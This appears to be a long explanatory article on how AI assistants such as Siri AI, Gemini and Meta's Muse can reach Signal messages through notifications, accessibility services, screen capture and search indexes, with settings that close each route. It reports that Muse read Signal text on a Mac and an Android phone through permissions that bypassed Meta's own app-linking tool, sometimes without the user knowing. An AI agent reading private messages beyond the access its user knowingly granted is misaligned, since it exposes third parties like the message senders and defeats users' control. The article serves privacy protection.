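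The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Apple fixes bug that allowed forensic access to deleted notifications* reports that Apple released a fix on 22 April 2026. iPhones should no longer keep copies of deleted messages, and Apple said the update also removes copies saved earlier. Signal welcomed the change. According to Information Age's *Apple patches bug used to read deleted messages* (2026), EFF said the fix had "addressed part of the issue", since the authorities have other ways to get the content of notifications or data about them. Even with the fix, Signal still has to give iOS the text of any message that iOS displays in a notification.

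The FBI case shows that a decrypted copy of a Signal message can exist in a database on the phone that neither Signal's database encryption nor its screenshot block protects. It does not show that Siri AI reads that database, because the FBI had the phone and used forensic tools that an AI agent does not have.

Ben can control how much text Signal puts in notifications. Signal has three levels of detail, as EFF explained in an April 2026 article on notification privacy. The fullest, called "Name, Content, and Actions" on iPhones and "Name and message" on Android, shows the sender's name and the whole message. Another shows only the name, and the most restrictive shows neither.

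With either of the restricted levels, Signal never gives the message text to the notification system, so an agent that reads notifications cannot find it there. Notes taken at the trial and quoted in Schneier on Security's *FBI Extracts Deleted Signal Messages from iPhone Notification Database* (2026) support this. They record that the iPhone stored message previews if Signal's settings allowed them. An agent could still learn that a message had arrived and when. At the "name only" level, it would also learn that the message came from Anna, which could be sensitive if she were a journalist's source. As with screenshots, the agent's access depends on the recipient's setting.

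### Gemini and Android notifications

Gemini can read notifications once the user has turned on Device Assistance, one of the Connected Apps in Gemini's settings. EFF reported this in October 2026, according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community. Simple functions such as setting a timer also depend on Device Assistance, so EFF thinks most people already have it on. People who turned it on only to set timers may also have given Gemini a way to read their messages.

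Device Assistance used to be called Utilities, as 9to5Google notes. In an analysis from before the release of Siri AI, the EFF says that Utilities can read, summarise and reply to notifications from Signal. Google's own examples do not mention Signal, but according to its help page *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*, written under the old name, users can ask for all their messages from one person word for word, or for the messages in a family group. Gemini summarises long conversations unless the user wants them in full. When Google wrote the page, Gemini could not read or play voice messages, images or videos.

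According to the same page, the Google app also needs a separate Android permission to read notifications before Gemini can read them. If that permission is off, Utilities still works except for its notification functions. The earlier EFF analysis also found that Gemini had no access to notifications by default and that users had to grant it.

EFF's estimate that most people have Device Assistance on is not an estimate of how many phones let Gemini read Signal notifications, because some of those phones will have the Android permission off. On the others, if Signal includes message text in its notifications, Ben can ask Gemini whether he has new messages, and Gemini can read him Anna's news about her job.

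Screen security does not prevent this because it protects only Signal's own window. Android displays the notification outside that window and gives its contents to any app with notification access. Gemini doesn't need to open Signal or look at the screen, so Signal has no screen-reading request to detect. Ben could have Screen security on, see a blank image whenever he tests it, and still have an assistant that reads new messages aloud.

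It is less clear what Google does with the text. EFF found nothing in the Utilities documentation about what information Google collects or stores from notifications. When EFF asked, Google replied in general terms that it had technical protections and used data responsibly. EFF concluded that no technical limit kept Google from accessing the text. Since EFF relied on missing documentation and an unhelpful answer, its evidence shows only that Google has not ruled out such access, not that Google keeps Signal messages.

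Turning off Keep Activity, Gemini's history setting, does not stop Gemini from using Utilities, according to Google. EFF found that Google still stored interactions with Gemini for 72 hours when the setting was off. Google said it did not review those conversations or use them to improve its models, but EFF regarded this as a policy choice, not something enforced by a technical barrier.

Third-party agents can ask for the same Android permission, which apps have long used to show phone notifications on a smartwatch. It covers notifications from other apps, so an agent that has it can receive each new Signal message as it arrives. Over a few weeks, the agent could collect a fairly complete record of what other people wrote to Ben. The record would not include his replies, or messages that arrived while he had the chat open and Signal showed no notification.

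### Notifications on iPhone

iOS has no comparable general permission for ordinary apps to read each other's notifications. The concern on an iPhone is mostly Apple's own software, which does process them. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, can summarise notifications from any app, including Signal. Siri can also read messages aloud through some headphones or a car's system when the user has turned on Announce Notifications.

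Apple has been clearer than Google about where message contents are processed. It said that its on-device models write the notification summaries, and that when a user asks Siri to read unread messages, the contents do not go to Apple's servers. EFF accepted that Signal notifications should therefore not leave the phone just because Apple Intelligence summarises them.

These assurances date from before Siri AI, which may handle a request on the phone or on Apple's servers. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* notes that nothing on the screen indicates which. Automatic summaries probably still stay on the phone, but this is less certain for a complicated question that Ben asks Siri AI involving a recent notification.

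### Search indexes and app connections

A developer can also have an app add short records of its content to the operating system's search index, such as Apple's Spotlight. A notes app might add the title and text of each note. When the user searches for a word, the system looks it up in the index without opening the app. Siri AI can use the same index to answer questions. If a messaging app added its chats, an assistant could find a message that had not been on the screen for years.

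Other interfaces let an assistant perform actions in an app. WhatsApp supports them on both systems, and EFF used it as an example. On Android, a user who has linked WhatsApp to Gemini can tell Gemini to text a friend that a secret meeting is off. Google receives the text because the user composes the message in Gemini and WhatsApp encrypts it only afterwards.

On an iPhone, WhatsApp used SiriKit, Apple's system for connecting other companies' apps to Siri. Researchers found that when someone dictated a WhatsApp message to Siri, Apple's servers received the text and details such as the recipient's phone number. Apple said this was expected behaviour for an app that uses SiriKit. EFF's account predates Siri AI, but it shows how an encrypted message can reach another company without anyone taking a screenshot or trying to open the app's files. This leak is on the sender's side, so Ben would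 be exposing his own words and the fact that he was writing to Anna.

Signal does not support Gemini's app connection, as EFF found in its earlier analysis and again in October 2026. Signal is therefore missing from the list of apps that a user can connect, and Gemini cannot read its content directly through that interface. The connection works only if the app's developer builds it, so Signal's developers have a control here that they lack over notifications and the screen.

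In Connected Apps, the entry that matters for notifications is Device Assistance, and screen context has its own setting elsewhere. If Ben doesn't see Signal in Connected Apps, he could easily but wrongly conclude that Gemini has no access to his Signal messages.

Gemini can also carry out tasks inside apps on the user's behalf. Google says in *Android's Agentic Future* that Gemini can access only the apps the user allows for these tasks, and that it is building new safeguards against prompt injection. The user's permission therefore matters even for an app that doesn't offer Gemini a connection.

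It is harder to establish what Signal makes available to Siri. Signal has an obvious reason to keep message text out of both Spotlight and Siri requests. EFF's analysis describes WhatsApp's link to Siri but not whether Signal has one, and Whittaker mentions programming interfaces without saying whether Signal gives Siri anything through them. A programmer could check Signal's open code to find out which records the iPhone app adds to Spotlight's index and which Siri requests it accepts. Until someone does, it remains uncertain whether Siri AI can search Signal chats.

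Siri AI's other sources can also contain information from Signal chats. According to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2*, iOS 27.2 let Siri AI draw on calendar event attendees, voicemails and Safari's browsing history, and recall past conversations with the user. If Ben puts a dinner with Anna in his calendar, Siri AI can find it there, even if they arranged it entirely on Signal. If he once asked Siri AI about one of her messages, the assistant may be able to recall that conversation after Signal has deleted the message.

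The table sets out what an agent needs for each route and how strong the evidence is that it could expose Signal content.

| Route | What the agent needs | Evidence for Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal's database on a phone | A way past the sandbox, plus the database key | Only possible; Whittaker names file access as a potential route |
| Signal's database on a computer | Access to the user's files, plus the database key | Only possible; ChatGPT reads Apple Messages on the Mac, but by an unspecified method |
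| Saved photos, downloads and copied text | Permission to read photos or files | Strong for content that the user has saved outside Signal |
| Notifications on Android | For Gemini, Device Assistance and notification access; for a third-party agent, notification access | Strong; EFF names Signal among the apps whose notifications Gemini can read |
| Notifications on iPhone | Apple's summaries or Announce Notifications | Strong that Apple's software processes the text; Apple says it does so on the device |
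| Gemini's app connection | A connection built by the app's developer | Closed; Signal does not support it |
| Spotlight and Siri requests | Content or functions that the developer offers to Apple's system | Shown for WhatsApp with the older Siri; not established for Signal |

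## Agents that read the screen through accessibility permissions

Software can also read a screen without taking a picture of it. Screen readers, which many blind people use, speak the contents of the screen aloud. A screen reader reads the words and buttons themselves, not an image. On Android it runs as an accessibility service, software that has the user's permission to read and operate other apps' screens. An AI agent can ask the user for the same permission.

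### What an accessibility service receives

Suppose Ben has a chat open that shows two messages. Anna has written that she got the job and her boss doesn't know yet, and Ben has replied with congratulations and an offer of dinner. A screenshot of the chat is a grid of coloured pixels. A program has to recognise the letters in the image to get the words, and work out from the layout which shapes are buttons.

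An accessibility service receives the words as text. Google's *AccessibilityNodeInfo*, a reference page for programmers, describes the content of a window as a tree of nodes. Each node represents one part of the window and lists the actions that a service can request there. Simplified, and with invented positions, the nodes for Ben's chat might look like this:

| Element | Text or label | Pixels from left and top | Possible action |
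|---|---|---|---|
| Text | I got the job! My boss doesn't know yet. | 40, 300 | Long press |
| Text | Congratulations! Dinner on Friday? | 380, 460 | Long press |
| Text field | Signal message | 120, 2200 | Enter text |
| Button | Send | 960, 2200 | Press |

The Send button may show only an arrow, but it also has a text label so that a screen reader can tell a blind user what the button does. An AI agent can use the label in the same way.

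The main difference between an accessibility service and a screenshot is that the service can also act on the phone. A screenshot contains only what Ben has on the screen, but an accessibility service can scroll up through the chat, go back to the list of conversations and open another one, reading as it goes. OmniMind, an AI agent for Android, relies on the service to click, type, scroll and read the screen, according to its *Permissions and storage*. Such an agent could write to Anna in Ben's name. It could probably also open Signal's settings and turn off Screen security.

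An accessibility service can read the content of windows only if its developer has declared in advance that it does so, according to Google's documentation. An agent would normally need this ability to find the right button in an unfamiliar app.

### Why Screen security leaves the text readable

Signal's screen security appears to rely on FLAG_SECURE, the secure-window flag. The flag's definition in Google's *Secure sensitive activities* covers only screenshots and non-secure displays, such as televisions, and does not mention accessibility services.

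Android's source code once contained a rule that hid everything in a window marked FLAG_SECURE from accessibility services, except those built for people with disabilities. In *Don't default accessibilityDataPrivate when the window is FLAG_SECURE*, Norman removed the rule without giving a reason. Since then, developers who want this protection have had to enable it separately.

Rahman (2026), in *Android 14 security feature aims to block malware from stealing 2FA codes*, tested whether an accessibility service could read short-lived login codes from a mock authenticator app. The app showed a code with no protection, then with FLAG_SECURE, and then with Android's separate marking for sensitive content. Only the marking stopped the service from reading the code.

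Rahman tested Android 14, released in 2023, and did not test Signal. But the result is consistent with Google's definition and Norman's change to the code. An agent could therefore read Ben's chats through accessibility even with Screen security on. To prevent this on Android, Signal would need to give the messages additional protection.

### What Muse did on Android and on the Mac

Whittaker complains that users are encouraged to grant third-party agents such as Meta's Muse deep permissions during setup. In many cases, she writes, these agents use accessibility settings, which exist to help people use their devices, as a "skeleton key" to other apps' data. She doesn't say which agents do this or on which systems. The Reuters test of Muse supports her complaint about accessibility settings on the Mac, but not on Android.

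Paul reports that on the Mac, Muse used accessibility and screenshot tools together to get the text of Signal messages. On the Android phone, it used its access to notifications. Both times it bypassed Connector, Meta's own tool for linking Muse to other apps, so a user who checked only the linked apps could have missed that Muse had access to the messages.

Muse was prompted in the test, but not in the incident that led to it. A Meta employee reported that Muse, running on her personal phone, had reminded her to answer a Signal message from her sister, though she was certain she had not given it access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had default permission to access push notifications on Android. This account comes from two people's posts on an internal forum, but the test confirmed that Muse could get Signal messages through push notifications.

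Meta has published less about Muse's permissions than about its security. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that people choose which apps Muse connects to and exactly how much access it gets, but does not list the permissions Muse requests on Android or iPhone. Users can explicitly grant Muse's permissions, as Meta says they do, and still be surprised by how much access they gave, because Android's notification permission covers many apps at once, including Signal.

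Muse runs on Meta's servers, in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) reserved for one user. Any message Muse reads on Ben's phone presumably has to go to that machine before Muse can use it. A separate program called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends from the machine to the internet. Sentinel might stop Muse from passing Anna's news to a stranger, but the news would already have left Ben's phone.

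Meta says its advertising systems do not receive people's conversations with Muse or the data on their virtual machines. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta can use queries to its models by default. Users can opt out of having their interactions train Meta's AI models, but Anna cannot opt out for a message that Ben's agent reads. Meta plans a confidential version by the end of 2026, in which only the user would hold the key to the virtual machine.

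The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned in October that agents could increase risks to consumers, and it is preparing guidance on how privacy law applies to agents. TechSpot's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default* (2026) reports that Meta has since agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme for Muse.

### The difference on Apple's systems

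The iPhone blocked the same requests in the Reuters test, according to Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026). This fits how iOS works. Its screen reader, VoiceOver, is part of the system, and iOS does not let ordinary App Store apps act as accessibility services for other apps. An agent installed from the App Store therefore can't get the tree of text and buttons from Signal. Bot Mutiny cautions that the result applies only to the setup Reuters tested.

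An agent could still ask Ben to share his screen. *Meta prepares screen viewing and web voice calls for Muse* (Shabanov, 2026) reports that Meta is working on persistent screen viewing for Muse, but gives no date for a wider release. If Muse used ordinary screen recording for this on an iPhone, Block Siri AI should keep Signal's messages out of the recording.

Macs give apps more access. In macOS 27.2, a single setting called Device Control and Data Access lets an app record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app. On 16 November 2026, Apple told developers it would split this setting in two, according to MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026).

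*macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes a description of the two new categories. Accessibility is only for assistive technologies, and developers have to go through an approval process to use it. System and App Protection Override is for apps that automate tasks, and users can limit it to particular apps, for example by allowing access to Mail but not Messages.

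This would let Ben use Muse for his email while keeping it out of Signal, but he would have to make that choice himself, because Signal cannot make it for him. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the new version was still in beta on 4 December. The same beta lets apps request access to particular sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access. Bot Mutiny notes that Apple is not revoking access that users approved earlier, so an agent that already has broad control may keep it after the update.

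### Marking messages as sensitive on Android

Signal could protect parts of its app without waiting for Google by marking them accessibilityDataSensitive, the Android marking that worked in Rahman's test. Android would then hide those parts from any accessibility service that has not declared itself a tool for people with disabilities, and ignore that service's attempts to press anything there. A declared tool such as TalkBack, Android's screen reader, could still read and operate them.

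The marking takes a single line of code, according to Manuel and Clifford. Microsoft's *View.IsAccessibilityDataSensitive Property* lists it as available since API level 34 (Android 14), although Manuel and Clifford present it as new in Android 16. Signal could therefore protect many phones that do not have the latest version of Android.

An engineer at the financial company Revolut told Google that Revolut had built its own defence against malware that misuses accessibility permissions, and was gradually replacing it with the marking. Signal is not known to use the marking. Whittaker's post describes only the screenshot block and asks for tools against third-party agents, but does not discuss the marking.

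Signal may have reason to be cautious, because some apps need the accessibility permission for harmless purposes but may not qualify as disability tools. Wispr Flow, an AI dictation app, cannot insert text into other apps without the permission, according to its *Accessibility Permission on Android*. Signal could reduce this problem by marking only the list of messages, not the text field. People could then still dictate replies, but apps that need to read earlier messages would no longer work.

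The marking would not have stopped Muse in the Android test, because Muse read the messages from notifications, which appear outside Signal's window. It would protect against agents that work like OmniMind.

### Google Play's ban on autonomous agents

Google also restricts accessibility permissions through its app store rules. *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information*, in wording that took effect on 28 January 2026, bars developers from requesting accessibility access for an app that "autonomously initiates, plans, and executes actions or decisions". Google describes this as a clarification of existing rules and warns that such apps could get around Android's privacy controls or act without the user's knowledge.

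The ban covers much of what AI agents are designed to do. It may be why Muse used notifications on Android and accessibility on the Mac, although Paul does not give a reason. Only Google can enforce the ban, so Signal cannot apply it to a particular agent.

The ban is aimed at apps that act on their own, so apps that only read the screen are less restricted. An AI app that only described the screen when the user asked might still qualify for the permission. Its developer would have to explain in the app what data it accesses, get the user's consent, and use a narrower permission if one were enough.

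Google's store rules also don't cover apps that people install from elsewhere. Since Android 13, the system has made it harder to grant accessibility permissions to an app installed from a downloaded file. Rahman notes that users could lift this restriction on the app's information page, at least before Android 14.

### Screen readers and AI as an assistive tool

Signal could also hide its messages from every accessibility service, but then a blind person who opened a chat would hear nothing. That would be far worse than the interference with some screen readers that Signal accepted on Windows.

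One answer is for the operating system to distinguish between kinds of service, as Android already does with the sensitive marking. This works only if agents cannot falsely declare themselves accessibility tools. Manuel and Clifford say that Google Play rejects apps that do so, and that Play Protect, Android's malware scanner, blocks them on users' phones. Malware from outside the store might escape detection for a while. A false declaration by a product as prominent as Muse would be much harder to hide, so the distinction should work well against the kind of agent Whittaker has in mind.

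It is harder to apply when an AI agent is itself the assistive tool. Someone with limited use of their hands might want to tell an agent to open Signal, read the latest message and send a reply. A blind person returning to a group chat with eighty unread messages might prefer a summary to hearing every one. Keeping agents out of Signal would deprive these users of that help.

An agent made mainly for disabled people could qualify as an accessibility tool and read the marked messages. Android's distinction depends on the app's purpose, not on where it sends the text. TalkBack can read Anna's message aloud without giving another company a copy, but an AI tool might send the same message to its developer's server without anyone breaking the rules.

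A disabled person who preferred a general-purpose agent could not use it to read Signal's messages, because the marking would block it. The wording of Google's ban on autonomous apps contains no exception for declared accessibility tools, so even an agent designed for disabled people might not be allowed to plan and carry out tasks. Google refers developers to more detailed guidance, which may be more lenient.

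Apple's planned permission for automation would be more flexible because it would let a user approve a general-purpose agent for Signal alone. But anyone could approve one for convenience, so Anna's privacy would again depend on Ben's choice. A system could protect her better by also distinguishing tools that process text on the device from those that send it to a server. Blind users could keep their ordinary screen readers under such a rule, but people who rely on more capable agents might lose access because many of those agents run on servers.

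## Which routes a user can close in the system settings

Users can close several of these routes, but no single switch keeps every AI agent out of Signal. The settings are in different menus on each device, and most stop only one assistant or one kind of access. The steps below are for users who have already updated Signal and checked its screenshot setting.

### iPhone: add Signal to Excluded Apps

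The iPhone needs iOS 27.2 or later, which Apple released in October 2026. Kasiya (2026), in *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access*, gives these steps:

1. Open Settings and tap Siri.
2. Tap Excluded Apps, then Add Apps.
3. Tap Signal, then the checkmark in the top-right corner.

To undo this, tap Edit on the same page, then the red circle beside Signal, Delete and the checkmark.

Apple describes the list as a choice of which apps Siri, Search and suggestions can access. EFF found that it also turns off Onscreen Awareness for those apps, according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2*. Suppose Anna messages Ben the start date of her new job, and Ben asks Siri to pick the date out of the open chat. If he has excluded Signal, Siri can't do it, and he has to type the date into his calendar himself. EFF regards lost features like this as a sign that the setting works.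 Someone who never used Siri with Signal loses little, but also excluding Apple's Messages app is a larger loss because Siri can then no longer read or answer texts.

The controls were much harder to use when Siri AI arrived in September, and EFF called them "pretty confusing". Users had to change several switches to keep Siri AI away from one app, or else turn Siri AI off altogether. Guides from that period also differed on which switches to use. The anoni.net community, drawing on EFF's September article, recommended turning off Show Content in Search for each app and warned that neither users nor developers could block Onscreen Awareness. *Siri's Access To Your Personal Data Is Greater Than Ever* (Adorno, 2026) directed readers to a switch called "Learn from this App". Anyone who followed such advice before iOS 27.2 should still add Signal to Excluded Apps.

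Apple's Excluded Apps setting works separately from Signal's Block Siri AI, so each can back up the other. Excluded Apps allows screenshots, while Block Siri AI blocks every screen capture in Signal. If a user pauses Block Siri AI to save an address from a chat, Excluded Apps should still keep Siri out of Signal. If Excluded Apps failed, Block Siri AI would still block screenshots. Someone who needs screenshots every day could leave Block Siri AI off and rely on Excluded Apps, but other screen-recording software could then capture the chats.

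Excluding Signal may also close the Spotlight route by keeping Signal's content out of the phone's search results, whether or not Signal adds anything to the index. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* infers this from Apple's wording, because the release notes do not list what Siri can still do with an excluded app.

The exclusion does not cover copies outside Signal, such as a photo Ben has saved from a chat or a dinner in his calendar. Apple's notes also do not mention automatic notification summaries. Ben can go further and turn off Siri AI, which for now brings back the older assistant, Siri Classic.

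### Mac: the same exclusion, but only for Siri

On a Mac with macOS 27, users can add Signal to the Excluded Apps list in System Settings. This is Signal's only advice for Mac users, and Signal has no screenshot block there as a second protection. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* describes the purpose of the exclusion as keeping Siri AI from "proactively" reading messages, so it is not entirely clear whether it also stops Siri from answering a user's questions about an open chat. EFF's finding on the iPhone suggests that Siri will refuse those questions too. Ben can check by opening a chat with nothing private in it and asking Siri what it contains.

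This step still matters for people in the European Union. Their iPhones lack Siri AI, but Apple (2026) said in June that users there would have it on macOS 27. Ben can also turn Siri AI off on the Mac, as Apple explains in its Mac user guide.

The exclusion applies to Siri and to Apple's search and suggestions. It does not apply to ChatGPT's desktop app, Google's Gemini, or Muse, which read Signal messages on a Mac in the Reuters test. Keverenge reports that on 19 November, the day before Signal's announcement, Google began giving Gemini the ability to operate Macs. A Mac owner who excludes Signal from Siri could therefore still install another agent that reads the same chats.

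Ben has to control those agents through the permissions he gives them. *Yeah, don't give Meta's Muse app access to your Mac* (Lovejoy, 2026) recommends refusing Muse that access entirely.

### Android: screen context and notification access

Android has no equivalent of Excluded Apps for screen context. A user can turn the feature off only for all apps at once. Google gives these steps:

1. Open the Gemini app and tap the profile picture or initial.
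2. Tap Settings, then Screen context.
3. Turn off both "Use text from screen" and "Use screenshot".

Google's menus vary. EFF's October account puts Screen context under "Device controls" and lists a single option, "Use screen and app data". Whichever version appears, a user needs to turn off everything on the Screen context page, because turning off only the screenshot option would still let Gemini use the text.

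This stops Gemini from deciding when to look at the screen. Users lose little, because they can still tap "Ask about…" when they want help with a web page or a photo.

That manual route also still works over a Signal chat, even with both options off. Other suggestions above Gemini's text box can send the screen's content as soon as Anna taps them. She can press and hold a suggestion and choose "Turn off auto-submit" so a stray tap doesn't upload a message.

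Anna can also make it harder to open Gemini by accident. She can give the power button another function in Android's settings, under System and then Gestures, and turn off "Hey Google" in the Gemini app, under "Talk to Gemini hands-free". Neither step blocks questions that someone asks Gemini on purpose. To block those, she has to turn on Signal's Screen security manually.

Screen security also helps where it is unclear which Gemini setting applies. *Gemini's floating overlay now helps you compare prices, check warranty terms* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes a Gemini panel that floats over shopping apps and takes a screenshot of the page behind it. Mehta and AssembleDebug do not say whether the screen context options control the panel. Because it relies on a screenshot, Signal's block should prevent it from reading a chat if someone opens it over one.

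Gemini's access to notifications has its own switch in Android's settings. Google gives this path, which can differ between phones:

1. Open the phone's settings and tap Apps, then Special app access.
2. Tap "Notification read, reply & control", then Google.
3. Turn off "Allow notification access".

On some phones the list is under Apps, More, Special access and Notification access.

This is usually a better choice than disconnecting Device Assistance, which would also stop Gemini from setting timers.

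The same list shows which other apps can read notifications. Muse used this access in the Reuters test on Android, so anyone who has installed it must also turn off its access there to close this route. A smartwatch app may also be on the list, and will stop passing messages to the watch if the user removes its access.

Someone who keeps Gemini's notification access should at least check its lock screen settings. Gemini can read messages aloud on a locked phone if the user has allowed it to work without unlocking and has turned on Android's "Sensitive notifications". Turning off "Use Gemini without unlocking", under "Gemini on lock screen" in the Gemini app, prevents someone who picks up the locked phone from getting Gemini to read the messages aloud.

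### All systems: hide message text in notifications

Turning off message text in Signal's notification settings hides it from every program that reads notifications, including ones the user has forgotten about. On an iPhone, the option is in Signal under Settings > Notifications > Notification Content. Activist Checklist, a site with security advice for activists, recommends "No Name or Content". Signal for Android has the same choice in its notification settings. The computer app has a separate setting, so Ben needs to change it on his Mac as well as his iPhone.

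This setting is less convenient for Ben, who will see that a message has arrived but must open Signal to find out who sent it and whether it is urgent. Showing only the sender's name is a reasonable compromise for people who do not need to hide who contacts them. Changing the setting does not delete text that an agent has already collected.

### All systems: review accessibility and file permissions

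The remaining permissions matter mostly for agents that the user has installed. Their names and places differ by system:

- **Mac:** Check Device Control and Data Access and Full Disk Access, under Privacy & Security in System Settings.
- **Android:** Check the installed services under Accessibility in the phone's settings, and each app's permission to read photos and files.
- **iPhone:** The main thing to check is which apps can see the photo library. Ben can limit an app to selected photos.
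- **Windows:** Ordinary programs can often read the user's files without asking, so uninstalling an unwanted agent is more reliable than looking for a permission to remove.

Users should not turn off a screen reader or another disability tool that they need. They have to decide whether an AI agent's help is worth the access it gets. On macOS 27.2 that access is nearly all or nothing, because an agent with full control of the Mac can operate Signal along with everything else.

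If Ben wants to keep such an agent, he can remove Signal from the Mac instead. The EFF guide to Signal lists reviewing linked devices as a step for more sensitive situations. Unlinking the Mac stops new messages from reaching it, but he also has to delete Signal's data from the Mac to remove the old ones. He would then have to read and write all his Signal messages on his phone.

### Anna and Ben before and after the steps

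Suppose Ben has a recent iPhone and a Mac linked to his Signal account. Siri AI is on for both devices, and he has given Muse full control of the Mac. Anna has an Android phone with Gemini set to English, screen context on and notification access allowed. Ben and Anna have both updated Signal without changing its settings, and their notifications show the full text of messages.

Anna sends Ben her news about the job. Ben's iPhone is fairly well protected because Signal blocks capture there by default. His Mac is the least protected device in the conversation, since Siri AI and Muse can both read the open chat. On Anna's phone, Gemini can read Ben's reply from a notification and may also see the chat once before Signal reacts.

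Ben and Anna then follow all the steps. Ben excludes Signal from Siri on both devices. He also removes Muse's control of the Mac and any access it has to his files. Anna turns off screen context and Google's notification access, and turns on Screen security by hand. Both hide message text in their notifications.

| Route | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Siri AI reading the screen of Ben's iPhone | Blocked by Signal | Blocked by Signal and by Apple's setting |
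| Siri AI reading the screen of Ben's Mac | Open | Closed by Excluded Apps, if it works as on the iPhone |
| Muse reading Signal on Ben's Mac | Open | Closed while Muse lacks the permissions |
| Gemini reading Anna's screen automatically | First attempt may succeed | Closed |
| Anna asking Gemini about an open chat | First attempt may succeed | Screen security should block it; Gemini's own settings do not |
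| Assistants reading new messages in notifications | Open on Anna's phone; Apple's software processes the text on Ben's devices | Closed for message text |
| Photos and text saved outside Signal | Open to any agent with access to them | Unchanged |

After these steps, Anna can't take screenshots in Signal, Ben no longer has Muse's help on his Mac, and both have to open Signal to see who has messaged them. Anything that Muse or an assistant collected earlier may still be in its maker's records.

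The result also depends on both Anna and Ben. If she had followed every step and he had followed none, Muse could still have read her news on his Mac. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, writing about ChatGPT's access to Apple Messages, advises people to consider whether the person they are talking to will respect their privacy. Anna can ask Ben to go through the settings with her, which is more useful than asking whether he uses AI. Signal will not notify her if he later gives another agent control of his Mac.

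## The opt-out Signal wants for developers

The settings that Anna and Ben changed protect only their own devices. Signal wants developers to be able to make that choice for everyone who uses their apps.

In the announcement of 20 November, Whittaker asks Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers "an easy and well-documented way" to opt their apps out of AI data access and processing. She wants the opt-out to cover at least screen reading, files, notifications, programming interfaces and other operating-system frameworks. It should also work "without undermining the core utility of an application", so a control that kept AI out but made chats hard to use would not qualify.

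Signal made a similar request in May 2025, when jlund asked for developers to be able to refuse system-level AI access to any sensitive information in their apps. Rudra (2026), in *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri*, writes that the request has not changed since. The aim is the same, but the new version is more specific, listing routes other than the screen and covering what an AI system does with the data as well as whether it can get it.

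### Why a user's setting is not enough

Whittaker wanted an opt-out for app developers, as Reuters correctly reported. Smalley instead reported that she wanted an easy way for users to opt out, which would affect a conversation very differently.

In its Encrypt It Already campaign earlier in 2026, EFF said users should be able to tell the system's AI not to access an app, even if they lost some features. Apple's Excluded Apps setting does this. Whittaker thanks Signal's allies for pushing for similar changes. However, if Ben excludes Signal on his phone, that has no effect on the phones of the other people in his chats.

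Whether Signal is excluded by default makes a large difference in a group. Suppose ten people each have one phone with an assistant that can read the screen, and each person independently has a 10 percent chance of changing any given setting. If users have to exclude Signal themselves, assistants can read it on an average of nine phones, and the chance that all ten people have excluded it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If Signal's developers exclude the app for everyone and users can reverse this, assistants can read it on an average of one phone, and the chance that they can't read it on any is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

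The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the calculation assumes people choose independently. A developer opt-out with a switch for users would greatly reduce the number of exposed devices, but it couldn't guarantee that a large group had none. In this example, the group would still have a 65 percent chance of including at least one open phone.

The opt-out also would not work on every phone. Ben would need a version of Signal that used it and an operating system that recognised it. But he would not need to find the right menu or know that the assistant could read his screen.

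Users also have to keep up with new AI features. People who followed the September guides to limiting Siri AI had to change their settings again after iOS 27.2. If a developer could refuse all AI access, the refusal would also cover features that Apple or Google added later. Whittaker's wording allows for this because her list of routes is open-ended.

### Why blocking all screenshots is a poor substitute

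Signal, as the developer, already chooses to block screenshots, and on iOS 27 the block protects everyone who updates the app. But it blocks both Ben and his assistant. To save a restaurant's address from a chat with a screenshot, Ben has to lift the protection against Siri AI as well. A control that applied only to AI would let him take screenshots and keep that protection.

Windows already has such a control, but only for web browsers. A browser can call SetInputScope with the value IS_PRIVATE, which marks a window as private browsing so that Recall does not save it. An ordinary app can stay out of Recall by blocking all capture of its window. Microsoft tells developers to do this by calling SetWindowDisplayAffinity with the value WDA_MONITOR, which makes the content appear only on the monitor.

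Sahib explains in *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default* that, starting with version 1.81, the browser Brave marks every tab as private to Windows, so Recall captures none of them. Users can still take screenshots and use screen readers normally, and they can turn Recall back on for their browsing in Brave's settings. Sahib writes that Signal's block partly inspired Brave's, and hopes Microsoft will offer the same control to all privacy-minded developers.

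Microsoft requires an app to register as a handler for http or https addresses, which tells Windows that it can open web pages, before the private marking will work. Signal might be able to qualify by registering for web links it has no reason to open, but this would be another workaround of the kind jlund complained about, and Microsoft could stop it. Windows can already leave one app out of Recall without blocking screenshots of it, so extending the control to messaging apps seems to be mainly a policy decision.

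Brave's method applies only to Recall, so another agent that takes ordinary screenshots can still capture a Brave tab. Signal's block on Windows stops most screen-capture software, so Signal would lose some protection if it replaced the block with a control that applied only to Recall.

Microsoft's other controls for Recall would not give Signal the same choice. Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall* describes filters that customers can add for particular apps, and a filter, on by default, that skips snapshots containing potentially sensitive information. Microsoft's software classifies what is sensitive, and it might miss Anna's news about her job. Developers can also attach sensitivity labels to content, but Microsoft offers these for companies that use data-loss prevention software, not for people chatting at home.

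### What developers can refuse now

Most of Apple's developer tools for Siri help apps give Siri more information. MacRumors' *Apple Preparing for Upcoming Siri Onscreen Awareness Feature* (2024) reported on an interface in iOS 18.2 that let developers make their apps' onscreen content available to Siri. In a session at its 2026 developer conference, Apple explained how developers can help Siri find an app's content through search, onscreen awareness and a semantic index, which can match content by meaning.

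Signal can decline to use these tools. Declining should be enough to keep chats out of the search index, because Apple leaves it to developers to connect their apps to Spotlight. But it doesn't stop agents from reading chats on the screen, so Signal had to block screen capture altogether.

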